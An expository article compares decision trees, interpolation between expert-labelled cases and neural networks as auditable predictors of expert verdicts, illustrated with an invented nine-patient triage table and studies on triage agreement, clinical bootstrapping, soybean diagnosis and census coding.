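# Decision trees, interpolation between expert-labelled cases, and neural networks as auditable predictors of expert judgement

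## The task, the three predictors and what an auditor needs

A predictor of expert judgement is a procedure that takes a description of a situation and predicts an expert's verdict on it. People build it from labelled cases, which are situations paired with experts' verdicts on them. They hold some of these cases back as test cases to check how often the procedure reproduces the expert's verdict. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) traces the idea back to a 1923 work by Wallace, who concluded that one could study jobs involving thinking as systematically as Frederick Taylor had studied manual labour.

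A predictor of expert judgement can be a decision tree, an interpolation between stored cases, or a neural network. The choice matters most when someone has to audit the predictor, which means inspecting it to find out why it gives its verdicts and whether any of them are wrong.

### Why imitate an expert

Expert verdicts are slow to collect. Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026), in *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, gave 30 written ambulance cases to 34 nurses in a Swedish region, who sorted each patient into one of four levels of urgency. The 30 cases took about 70 minutes. At that pace, one nurse would need about 39 hours to label a thousand cases, and getting a second opinion on each would double that time.

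The nurses also disagreed, although they all read the same descriptions and used the same triage rules. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything under 0.67 counts as poor. When the question was simply whether a patient was urgent or not, alpha fell to 0.47. In nine of the 30 cases, the nurses' ratings covered all four levels of urgency, and in only three did every nurse give the same answer. Years of experience made no detectable difference.

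Some groups of experts agree much more than others. In *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)*, two ophthalmologists judging urgency reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.22. In *Development and Feasibility Study of a Triage Tool for Early Referral*, four specialists using a structured referral tool for chronic back and leg pain reached 0.79. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from how the question is asked, which is worth improving before building a predictor of the answers.

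Asking experts to write down their rules often fails. Schwartz, Wiles and colleagues, in *Connectionist, rule-based and Bayesian decision aids*, describe a "knowledge elicitation bottleneck" in medicine, where experts have considerable difficulty explaining how they reach a diagnosis. Labelled cases avoid this problem because the expert only has to judge them.

A model fitted to an expert's judgements can even be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had used the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scales to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses. The typical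 psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnosis and the typical model's 0.31, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to. When he fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologist.

The reason is that the human judge "lacks the machine's reliability". A tired or distracted psychologist rates the same profile differently on different days, and the weighted sum does not. Goldberg's algebra shows when this is enough to win. Four correlations go into it:

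- Rₑ: between the true diagnoses and the best linear model of them
- Rₛ: between the judge's ratings and the linear model of the judge
- G: between those two linear models
- C: between what the two linear models leave unexplained

The judge's accuracy is then G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²), and the model's accuracy is simply G·Rₑ. Subtracting one from the other gives the model's advantage:

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

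The model is more accurate than the judge in one respect, because it applies the same weights to every case, and less accurate in another, because it misses any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express. With Goldberg's averages, the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, so the model is slightly more accurate overall.

That margin should not be overstated. A model also copies any misconception the judges share, a warning Goldberg takes from Cronbach and Gleser. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical model, but it requires 29 people to rate every patient. A weighted sum is too inflexible to reproduce a judge's random errors. A more flexible predictor can reproduce them, and one that matches every labelled case exactly will reproduce any errors in those labels.

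### Nine patients and a tenth

A small invented example makes the methods easier to compare. It is not medical advice. A nurse scores the urgency of nine patients from 0 to 100, based on their temperature and breathing rate. A score of 50 or more means "see now".

| Breaths a minute | 37 °C | 38.5 °C | 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| 35 | 70 | 80 | 95 |

A new patient arrives with a temperature of 39.1 °C and 29 breaths a minute, and matches none of the nine labelled cases. The four cases that surround the patient on these two measures have scores of 45, 65, 80 and 95, so the nurse would have let one of them wait and seen the other three immediately.

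This predictor receives two inputs, so its input dimension is 2. Real problems have more inputs. Schwartz and colleagues worked with 276 patients who had come to a Brisbane hospital with acute abdominal pain. Doctors recorded 41 signs, which became 159 inputs when each possible value of a sign was given its own input.

### Three ways to build the predictor

A decision tree is a fixed sequence of questions about the inputs, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. A tree for the nine patients could start with whether the patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute. Each end point, called a leaf, has one verdict for every input that reaches it, so two rather different patients can get the same score. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend trees for fairly clean tables of data in which each input is meaningful on its own, as temperature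 is.

Interpolation keeps the labelled cases and computes the verdict for a new input from the verdicts on nearby ones. Someone has to define "nearby", for example by deciding whether a patient who is one degree warmer is closer than one who takes five more breaths a minute. The labelled cases don't determine this, and someone must also choose the formula that blends the neighbours' scores. But the expert's own verdicts remain visible. Rudin and colleagues consider some form of reasoning from stored cases suitable for any type of data.

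A neural network consists of layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. A training procedure fits the weights to the labelled cases. After training, the network can produce a verdict using only the weights, so nobody has to keep the cases. Networks are most useful for raw inputs such as images, sound or text, where a single element (a pixel, for example) means little by itself.

All three predictors can match the nurse's judgement on all nine patients and still give different predictions for the next one, as they will for the patient with a temperature of 39.1 °C and a breathing rate of 29 breaths a minute.

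The same thing happens with real patients. On 30 test cases, Schwartz and colleagues' best decision tree got 18 right, their best network 19 and a simple probability calculation based on Bayes's formula 17. But the three methods got different patients right. On a measure of association between the methods' classifications, no pair scored above 0.55, and the tree and the Bayesian calculation averaged 0.35. Thirty patients are far too few to rank the methods, but enough to show that methods with similar accuracy can make different mistakes.

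### Four questions for the audit

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field, which make the model, its predictions or its data easier for people to understand. They add that such a model does not create trust. It lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide against. For a predictor of expert verdicts, that decision comes down to four questions:

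1. Does it answer every input, and on what basis?
2. Can I follow this verdict?
3. Which labelled cases support it?
4. Can I correct one error without causing others?

Coverage comes first because a predictor can return a number for almost any input. Suppose a patient has a temperature of 41.5 °C and takes 45 breaths a minute. This patient lies beyond every case the nurse scored, in a coverage gap, which is a region of possible inputs with no labelled case. The patient at 39.1 °C is also in a gap, but one with labelled cases on all sides. An auditor wants to know whether a score in a gap is based on neighbouring cases, comes from a rule that happens to extend that far, or has no defensible basis. The predictor can instead abstain, which means that it returns no score and the case passes to a person.

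Someone can follow a verdict if they can work out the score from the inputs themselves. Following a verdict can reveal faults unrelated to the method, such as mistyped inputs. Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use for the risk of reoffending. It could require more than 130 variables, and typing errors in them have affected its results. A nurse who can follow a two-input calculation has a fair chance of noticing that a colleague typed 39.1 instead of 36.1. When nobody can follow the predictor, its makers may offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of the verdict that a second method produces afterwards. Or they may fit a surrogate, a simpler model (often a decision tree) that approximates the predictor and that people can read. Either way, the auditor reads a substitute and has to ask how faithful it is to the predictor.

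A verdict is traceable if an auditor can work back from it to the labelled cases, rules or tests that support it. A verdict can be easy to follow but impossible to trace, as when a clinic applies a one-line rule and nobody recorded where the rule came from. Traceability matters when a label turns out to be bad. If the thermometer was faulty when the nurse scored one of the nine patients, someone has to find out which later verdicts depended on that patient's label.

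An auditor also needs to know what else a correction changes. Suppose a senior colleague decides that the patient with 38.5 °C and 25 breaths a minute should have scored 55, not 45. The correction moves that patient from waiting to "see now", as intended, but it may also change the score of the patient with 37 °C and 25 breaths a minute, whose score of 30 nobody disputed. The usual safeguard is to rerun test cases after every correction and look for new errors. The invented example has no test cases because all nine cases went into the predictor, and an auditor would be right to object.

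### Three kinds of label

The nurse's scores are expert judgements, but many of the best-documented comparisons between trees, interpolation and networks use other labels. Some use later outcomes, such as what turned out to be wrong with the patient. Others use the output of a large computation, such as a precomputed table of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. How well a method predicts one kind of label is weak evidence of how well it predicts another.

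Schwartz and colleagues used the patients' final diagnoses as labels, and the hospital doctors' first impressions matched them in 21 of the 30 test cases. If the first impressions had been the labels, the doctors would have scored 30 out of 30 by definition, and the tree's score of 18 and the network's 19 would have changed by an unknown amount. The yardstick also mattered in Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), which pooled 35 studies that, like Goldberg's, compared a judge with a linear model of that judge. The models' advantage was greater when the yardstick was objective than when it was a test score or someone's opinion.

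A predictor of expert verdicts succeeds when it matches the experts, who may be wrong and who disagree with each other. Prospect's *Signal failure*, a review of a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, questions the habit of treating these disagreements as noise around a right answer and asks what the "signal" is supposed to be.

Outcomes are often missing for reasons connected with the experts, so they are a less reliable standard than they seem. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Whether the patient could recover is known for only 38.3% of them, because the others died after doctors withdrew life support. The researchers labelled the patients with unknown outcomes in ten defensible ways, some based on past decisions and some on a panel of 38 experts, and trained a model on each set of labels.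 The models did about equally well on patients with known outcomes. But among test patients with unknown outcomes, 19.6% got "no chance of recovery" from at least one model and a chance above 10% from another. Accuracy on the known outcomes could not show which model to believe for these patients.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, measured the conflict more directly. Of their 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients, 1,429 had unknowable outcomes, and three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances if treatment had continued. Making the neural network agree more closely with the experts on these patients generally made it less accurate on the patients with known outcomes. A developer therefore has to choose how much weight to give each kind of label. The loss of accuracy does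 not show that the experts were wrong, since they were judging different patients. Shen and colleagues also note that the experts' disagreement may reflect real uncertainty about something no one can observe.

Computed labels have a different weakness, which is that they are more consistent and easier to obtain than expert judgements. The same computation on the same inputs always gives the same answer, and anyone who wants more labels can compute them. A method that stores a table of such labels well has not been tested on a few hundred verdicts from people who contradict each other. Another problem arises when the label follows by formula from measurements that are among the inputs. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, show with the early prediction of sepsis that a model then learns only to reconstruct the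 formula. It performs perfectly on test cases built the same way but fails badly on real patients for whom some of those measurements are missing.

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that matching the labels is not the same as being accurate, even when the labels are reliable. A decision maker usually needs to know what would happen under a different course of action, but the label records what did happen.

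Changing only the training labels can affect how well a model matches expert judgement. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), researchers trained two identical copies of a language model on a medical scoring task, one with a benchmark's original labels and the other with recomputed labels. Nothing else differed. Against physicians' labels on 50 test cases, which is a small sample, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% and the other averaged 51.9%.

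*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes much the same design for a newer substitute, an AI model's verdicts in place of a clinician's. Anyone who claims that the substitute loses nothing should train a second model on clinicians' labels, with the same cases, number of labels and computing power, and compare the two. A hospital that buys a finished product cannot run this comparison, but it can ask the vendor where the labels came from.

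## The case for decision trees

The main argument for decision trees is that a buyer, such as a hospital, can read the whole predictor. Each verdict comes from a short series of questions that a person can work through by hand, so an auditor doesn't need a second method to reconstruct how the tree produced it.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against the usual alternative of building a predictor that nobody can read and then explaining it with a second model. Readable models "provide their own explanations", she writes, and these are faithful to what the model computes. A second model's explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the original on every input, people could use it instead. If it matches on 90% of inputs, the auditor doesn't know which tenth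 of the explanations are wrong.

Two models can give the same verdicts for different reasons, so even close agreement is not enough. Rudin's example is COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history, so the race term may only have compensated for a poor fit. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

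She contrasts COMPAS with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. A list like this is a decision tree with all its branches on one side. The rules had rates of correct and false alarms similar to those of COMPAS. The labels were arrests rather than expert judgements, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a tree can imitate an expert.

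Short rules also make omissions visible. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge could see such an omission immediately in a model with three rules. Short rules also require fewer entries, which leaves fewer chances for typing mistakes. If people get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one mistake, while a form with three has a 3% chance.

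Rudin proposes that organisations introducing unreadable predictors should have to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. She expects little or no difference in accuracy for tables of meaningful inputs, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Watching the expert work

One way to build a decision tree is to interview an expert. FastML's *How a Russian mathematician constructed a decision tree* reprints Edward Frenkel's account of doing this as a student in the 1980s. A doctor, Sergei Arutyunyan, was treating patients whose immune systems were rejecting transplanted kidneys, and had to decide quickly whether to remove the kidney. He had about 40 measurements for each of roughly 270 patients and wanted criteria that other doctors could use.

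Frenkel first asked the doctor which measurements mattered. This didn't help much, because the doctor answered with specific cases. So Frenkel picked 30 patients at random and turned the task into a game. The doctor sat across the room and asked for facts about a patient until he could give a verdict, and Frenkel read the answers from the file. Whenever the doctor asked different questions from last time, or the same ones in a different order, Frenkel interrupted to ask why. The doctor never needed more than three or four questions.

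The resulting tree uses four of the 40 measurements. The first question is whether an index of resistance in the kidney's blood vessels is above 0.79. If it is, the decision is to operate. If not, the next question is about the kidney's volume. No patient needs more than four questions. Frenkel then tested the tree on the other 240 or so patients, and it accurately diagnosed about 95% of them.

Frenkel himself reported the 95% figure many years later. During the game he had checked the doctor's verdicts against what happened to the patients. He probably checked the tree the same way, in which case the figure reflects the doctor's skill as well as how well the tree imitated him. The method is still a good one, because the doctor only had to say what he wanted to know next, which is much easier than stating a rule. He also determined the order of the questions, so the tree records some of his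 reasoning as well as his conclusions.

Interviewing experts is slow, however. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, estimates that it typically yields a few rules per person per day, while a complex task may need hundreds or thousands.

### Growing a tree from labelled cases

Quinlan's alternative was ID3, a program that builds the tree from labelled cases. If all the cases in a group have the same verdict, ID3 makes a leaf. If not, it tries each input as the next question and keeps the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the verdict. It then splits the cases by their answers and repeats this in each group. In Quinlan's example of 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some activity, the uncertainty starts at 0.940 bits. Asking about the weather outlook (sunny, overcast or rain) removes 0.246 bits and asking about humidity removes 0.151, so outlook becomes the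 first question.

ID3 grew out of a challenge from the computer scientist Donald Michie to decide whether a chess position with king and rook against king and knight was lost for the knight's side within a fixed number of moves. Michie (1982) describes the patterns as easy for chess masters to recognise but "effectively impossible to program". In one chess problem that Quinlan reports, describing 1.4 million positions by 49 yes-or-no features reduced them to 715 different combinations. Trees built from a random fifth of these classified more than 84% of the rest correctly, and in a simpler problem the figure was 98%. The labels are facts about chess positions rather than masters' opinions, so they contain none of the disagreement found in expert verdicts. A correct tree for all 715 combinations has about 150 nodes (questions and leaves), which makes it hard to read.

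CART (classification and regression trees), a method from 1984, works in much the same way but uses only yes-or-no questions. It usually measures uncertainty by Gini impurity, which is the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group have different verdicts (with the first put back before the second is drawn). If a fraction *p* of the group has one verdict and *q* the other, the impurity is 1 − *p*² − *q*².

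The nine patients show how this works. The nurse would see four of them now and let five wait, so the impurity is 1 − (4/9)² − (5/9)² = 0.494. There are four possible first questions, with each threshold halfway between two of the values in the table of patients:

| First question | Impurity afterwards |
|---|---|
| More than 30 breaths a minute? | 0.185 |
| More than 20 breaths a minute? | 0.296 |
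| Temperature over 39.25 °C? | 0.444 |
| Temperature over 37.75 °C? | 0.481 |

The question about 30 breaths wins. All three patients above that rate are "see now", so their impurity is zero. The other six include one "see now" and have an impurity of 0.278, and weighting this by six ninths gives 0.185. Among those six, the best next question is whether the temperature is over 39.25 °C. The four cooler patients can all wait. The two at 40 °C have different verdicts, and asking whether they take more than 20 breaths separates them. The finished tree is:

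1. More than 30 breaths a minute? If yes, see now.
2. If no, is the temperature over 39.25 °C? If no, wait.
3. If yes, more than 20 breaths a minute? If yes, see now. If no, wait.

The new patient, with a temperature of 39.1 °C and 29 breaths a minute, gets "wait" after two questions.

Many people would object to that verdict. The nurse would have seen three of the four surrounding patients immediately, and the tree would classify this one as "see now" if the temperature were 0.2 °C higher or the patient took two more breaths a minute. It's hard to believe that any nurse's judgement changes so abruptly. The nurse never mentioned the thresholds of 30 breaths and 39.25 °C, which are just midpoints. A threshold of 27 or 33 breaths would fit the nine patients equally well.

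The tree's threshold is visible, so an auditor who doubts it can ask the nurse to score a few patients with 26 to 34 breaths a minute and then move the threshold. Builders can also soften a threshold. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues describe rules whose conditions can be partly met, so that if a disease normally occurs in September, August counts almost as much. The reader then has to follow some arithmetic as well as the questions.

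Neither remedy helps much when the verdict depends on a balance between inputs. In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease, a commercial program based on ID3, ten points, each labelled by whether it was on the line X = Y. Expert-Ease divided the plane into areas of "yes" and "no" instead of producing the obvious rule, "yes if X equals Y", because each question in such a tree concerns a single input. More cases make the areas smaller, but the program never produces that rule.

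### What experts say and what they do

The soybean project also produced a well-known comparison between rules that experts stated and rules that a program induced from their verdicts. Michalski and Chilausky published it in 1980. For one set of rules, the researchers wrote down plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnosed soybean diseases. For the other, a program worked out rules from a few hundred cases that plant pathologists had diagnosed. The induced rules were not a tree, but anyone can turn a tree into rules of this kind by writing out the path to each leaf. Michalski and colleagues reported these results for 340 cases in 1983:

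| | Rules stated by experts | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of suggestions | 2.90 | 2.64 |

Here the program learned from expert verdicts, so the result is directly relevant to building a predictor of them. The experts' rules nearly always included the right disease among the suggestions, which suggests that the pathologists knew which signs mattered, but the rules were much worse at choosing between the candidates. Experts seem to describe what they look at fairly well but explain how they weigh it rather badly. Frenkel avoided this problem by building his tree from the doctor's questions about real patients.

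The exact size of the gap is less certain. The researchers gave the main signs 80% of the weight in the experts' rules and the supporting signs 20%, and that weighting may have caused some of the errors. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports that Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham could not reproduce the published results for the experts' rules from the public copy of the data, and concluded that the copy differed from the original. Two of the experts' rules also conflicted with the public copy. One rule required below-normal rainfall for a root disease, but all ten cases of that disease had above-normal rainfall. The expert may have been wrong, or someone may have copied the rule or the data incorrectly.

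Hand-built rules have also held up better elsewhere. In *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, Ben-David and Frank compared 36 machine-learning models on 390 loan cases with a credit-scoring program that a leading Israeli financial institution had built from experts' knowledge. The program gave the correct grade 43.3% of the time and the best model 48.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seven models did significantly better than the program when the researchers treated the grades as numbers and measured the size of the errors. The study measured accuracy against the correct grade, which may differ from the grade an expert would have given.

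Bloomfield cautions that an induced rule may look reasonable to an expert and predict their verdicts without being the rule they use. Some critics think experts don't use rules at all. This doesn't make the tree's predictions less accurate, but it does mean an auditor shouldn't take the path through the tree as the expert's reasons.

Experts can read the path a decision tree takes to its answer and object to it. Quinlan describes a medical problem in which the tree-building method chose the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, as the best question. Specialists thought other inputs were more relevant. Their complaint led researchers to a fault in the method, which favours inputs with many possible values because they divide the cases into smaller groups. One solution was to allow only two answers to each question, as CART does.

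### One corrected label, a different tree

Bloomfield also found that adding a single case could make Expert-Ease produce a substantially different tree, sometimes with questions about inputs the old tree didn't use. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has just approved the old tree.

Correcting one label, as in the previous section, changes the question at every step of the tree. A senior colleague raises the score of the patient with 38.5 °C and 25 breaths a minute from 45 to 55, which changes the verdict from "wait" to "see now". Splitting at 20 breaths a minute now gives the lowest impurity, so it becomes the first question. The next question is whether the temperature is over 37.75 °C, and the last is whether the patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute.

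The trees' verdicts have changed much less than their diagrams. The two trees disagree only about patients with temperatures between 37.75 and 39.25 °C and between 20 and 30 breaths a minute, the area around the corrected patient. The new patient is in that area and now gets "see now". The patient with 37 °C and 25 breaths, whose score nobody disputed, still waits. So an auditor should compare the trees' verdicts, not their diagrams. The change stays within this area only because the nine patients form a complete grid. With real data it may spread further, so the auditor has to rerun the test cases.

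Wrong labels can also make a tree larger. When Quinlan changed the label of one of his 14 Saturday mornings, the smallest tree that fitted them all went from eight nodes to twelve. To counter this, he used a statistical test that rejects a question unless its connection with the verdict is very unlikely to be due to chance. With this test in place, replacing 5% of the labels in a chess problem with random ones gave an error rate of 2.6%, while doing the same to 5% of the values of every input gave 11.9%. For a hospital using a tree like this, careless measurements would be a bigger risk than a few wrong labels.

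### Finding the smallest good tree

ID3 and CART are greedy, which means that they choose the best question at each step and never go back to fix a bad choice. Rudin warns that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The alternative is to search all possible trees for the one that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the accuracy a builder would give up to remove one leaf. The three-question tree for the original nine patients has four leaves and no errors, so it scores 4λ. Asking only about 30 breaths gives two leaves and one error in nine, for a score of 0.111 + 2λ. The single question is therefore better if λ is above about 0.056.

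Rudin and colleagues compare two trees on Monk 2, an artificial benchmark whose labels follow from a formula. CART's tree had 16 leaves and was right on 69.4% of the test cases. A tree from GOSDT, a program that searches for the optimal tree, had nine leaves and was right on 73.2%. But in 2021 the best search methods took about ten minutes for thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs, and their running time often grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Measurements such as temperature also had to be converted into yes-or-no inputs first.

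Small trees may be enough for many human judgements. In *Generating rules from examples of human multiattribute decision making should be simple*, Ben-David and Sterling (2005) studied four sets of such judgements, including 1,000 assessments by social workers of the risk to children living at home and 488 ratings of job applicants by psychologists. They concluded that most such problems don't need a tree with more than seven to ten branches. However, each set had only four to ten inputs, and they preferred a method that used a handful of stored examples instead of a tree.

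Often no single tree is best. A Rashomon set is the collection of models that are about as accurate as the most accurate one. For the nine patients, the single question about 30 breaths gets one case wrong, because it lets the patient with 40 °C and 25 breaths wait. Another small tree gives "see now" to anyone above 39.25 °C or 30 breaths. It also gets one case wrong, by rushing the patient with 40 °C and 15 breaths. The two trees are equally accurate, but a nurse could probably choose between them. Rudin and colleagues recommend building many readable models and letting experts in the field choose, partly because the experts' reasons help define what "readable" should mean.

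### Conditions that make no difference

The path through even a small tree can be a misleading explanation of its verdict. In the original tree, the patient with 40 °C and 15 breaths a minute meets three conditions on the way to "wait": at most 30 breaths, over 39.25 °C and at most 20 breaths. The last is enough by itself, because anyone with at most 20 breaths waits, whatever their temperature. From the full path, a reader might think that the high temperature was a reason to wait.

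Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found unnecessary conditions on decision-tree paths almost everywhere they looked, including in textbook examples and in trees that programs had optimised for size. They also prove that the unnecessary part of a path can be arbitrarily larger than the part that matters. They argue that decision trees are not interpretable if "interpretable" means that explanations are short. They worry that a physician reading a long path could lose sight of the symptoms that decided the diagnosis.

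*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) shows that a condition can be dropped if the remaining ones still rule out every path to the opposite verdict. Both paths to "see now" in the nurse's tree require more than 20 breaths, so "at most 20 breaths" rules them out on its own. Izza and colleagues show that a computer can remove the extra conditions in negligible time.

Finding out which of a tree's conditions mattered takes a second procedure, so the tree doesn't fully explain its own predictions. But that procedure works on the tree itself and removes only conditions that are provably unnecessary. The auditor therefore doesn't have to question how closely the shorter explanation matches the predictor. Rudin warns of that uncertainty when a second model explains the first.

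## The case for interpolating between expert-labelled cases

People who favour stored cases think that experts judge cases better than they state rules, so a predictor should use their judgements instead of their rules. The soybean results and Frenkel's interviews with the kidney doctor both support this view. Moghaddass and Rudin (2018) observe in *Bayesian Patchworks* that doctors often diagnose a patient by comparing them with earlier patients, and that medical and business schools teach through cases for the same reason.

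When a verdict rests on named cases, people can also dispute those cases or their relevance. Suppose a predictor's output is that a patient can wait, because an earlier patient with a temperature of 38.5 °C and 25 breaths a minute waited. The nurse can object that today's patient is breathing faster, or that the earlier patient should not have waited.

Waltz (1991) argues in *Commercial Applications of Massively Parallel Supercomputers for the 90's* that a library of stored cases also covers rare cases better than rules do. He points out that in many fields the frequency of a kind of case is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank (Zipf's law). If there are 1,000 kinds of case and each needs its own rule, rules for the 100 most common kinds cover 69% of the cases that arrive, and rules for the next 100 add only 9%. Nobody is likely to write rules for the rarest kinds, but the library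 can include a rare case after it has occurred once. Waltz worked for Thinking Machines, which sold the supercomputers that large libraries needed at the time, so he had a commercial interest in the argument.

### Scoring the new patient

The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies the verdict of the most similar stored case. It needs a measure of distance. For the nine patients, a natural choice is to count 1.5 °C or 10 breaths a minute as one step, because those are the gaps in the nurse's table. The distance between two patients with temperatures *t* and *t*′ and breathing rates *b* and *b*′ is then

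d = √( ((t − t′)/1.5)² + ((b − b′)/10)² )

The new patient, with a temperature of 39.1 °C and 29 breaths per minute, is 0.57 steps from the patient who scored 45. The patients who scored 65 and 80 are each 0.72 steps away, and the one who scored 95 is 0.85. Nearest neighbour therefore gives 45, which means "wait", although the next three closest patients were all "see now".

Distance-weighted averaging also uses the other patients' scores. Each stored score *yᵢ* gets a weight *wᵢ* that shrinks with distance *dᵢ*, for example 1/dᵢ², and the prediction is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. With all nine patients, this gives 60.

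Multilinear interpolation uses only the cases at the corners of the grid cell that contains the new input. With two inputs there are four corners and the method is called bilinear. The new patient is 0.4 of the way from 38.5 to 40 °C and 0.4 of the way from 25 to 35 breaths, so the score is

0.6 × 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 65 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 95 = 66.2

The weights are 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. With three inputs there would be eight corners, and the number doubles with each further input.

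Bilinear scores change gradually, whereas the decision tree switches from "wait" to "see now" at a threshold. One more breath a minute adds 3.3 points to this patient's score, and another tenth of a degree adds 1.2. Corrections also have limited effects. If the senior colleague raises the score of 45 to 55, the new patient's score rises by 3.6 points and the other eight labelled patients' scores stay the same.

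A Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain its prediction is. It treats the unknown scores as random quantities that are more strongly correlated the closer two patients are, for instance with covariance k(x, x′) = σ²·exp(−d²/2ℓ²). Here σ is how much scores vary overall and ℓ is the distance over which they stay similar. If *m* is the score the builder expects before seeing any labels, **K** holds the covariances between the stored cases and **k** those between the new patient and each stored case, then

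prediction = m + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**y** − m)

variance = σ² − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**

With m = 50, σ = 30 and ℓ = 1 step, the new patient scores 71, with a standard deviation of 5. The patient with 41.5 °C and 45 breaths, who lies beyond every labelled case, scores 69, with a standard deviation of 26. That score is implausibly low for someone so ill, because predictions move back towards 50 far from the labelled cases, but the auditor can tell from the large standard deviation not to rely on it.

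| Method | Score | Verdict | What it reports about its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 45 | Wait | Distance to the case it copied (0.57 steps) |
| Average weighted by 1/d² | 60 | See now | Nothing, unless the builder adds the spread of the scores |
| Bilinear interpolation | 66 | See now | Nothing, but the four corner scores (45 to 95) are there to read |
| Gaussian process | 71 | See now | A standard deviation (5 points) |

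All four methods reproduce the nurse's nine scores exactly, so the builder's choice of formula determines whether this patient waits. An auditor has to treat that choice as a separate judgement and test it.

An auditor can roughly test interpolation on the stored cases by hiding the patient in the middle of the table. The four closest remaining patients are all one step away, and their scores average 49, close to the nurse's 45. Nearest neighbour would use only one of these four scores, which range from 20 to 80. Asking the nurse to score some patients between the grid points would be a better test.

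The Gaussian process's standard deviation needs checking too. The nurse's scores **y** don't appear in the formula for the variance, which depends only on where the labelled patients are and on the builder's settings. If ℓ is half a step instead of one, the new patient's score falls only from 71 to 69, but the standard deviation rises from 5 to 22. Builders usually fit σ and ℓ to the labels, so the scores affect the variance indirectly, but nine patients are too few to fit these settings reliably.

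Some of its weights are also hard to defend as precedents. With ℓ at one step, the patient with 37 °C and 25 breaths has a weight of −0.12, so if the nurse raised her urgency rating for this patient, the predicted urgency of the new patient would fall slightly.

### The 1990 census

*Trading MIPS and Memory for Knowledge Engineering* (Creecy and Masand, 1992) is one of the best-known comparisons between stored cases and hand-written rules, and it used real expert verdicts. The US Census Bureau had to sort an estimated 22 million written answers about people's work into 232 industries and 504 occupations. Doing this by hand would have cost about $15 million. The Bureau had spent eight years developing an expert system for the task, using word lists from its clerks' manuals and special rules for difficult cases.

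To test the expert system, the Bureau had assembled 132,247 answers from the 1980 census. Clerks coded each one three times and experts reviewed the codes. Creecy and Masand's team used this collection as the predictor itself, comparing each new answer with all the stored ones. The table shows the share of answers that each system could code at least as accurately as the clerks, who got about 10% of industries and 14% of occupations wrong:

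| | Nearest neighbour | Hand-built expert system |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63% | 57% |
| Occupation | 57% | 37% |
| Overall | about 60% | about 47% |
| Work to build it | 4 person-months | 192 person-months |

Both systems left the remaining answers to the clerks. For nearest neighbour, the team set each category's confidence threshold as low as it could without getting too many test cases wrong.

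For occupations, the team gave more weight to words that were concentrated in fewer categories. Simply counting shared words would have worked badly, because words like "the" and "industry" occur everywhere. Each word's weight was the sum of the squared probabilities that an answer containing it belongs to each category, so a word spread evenly over ten categories gets 0.1 and a word found in only one gets 1. The program then found the 12 closest stored answers, added up their match scores by category and chose the category with the highest total.

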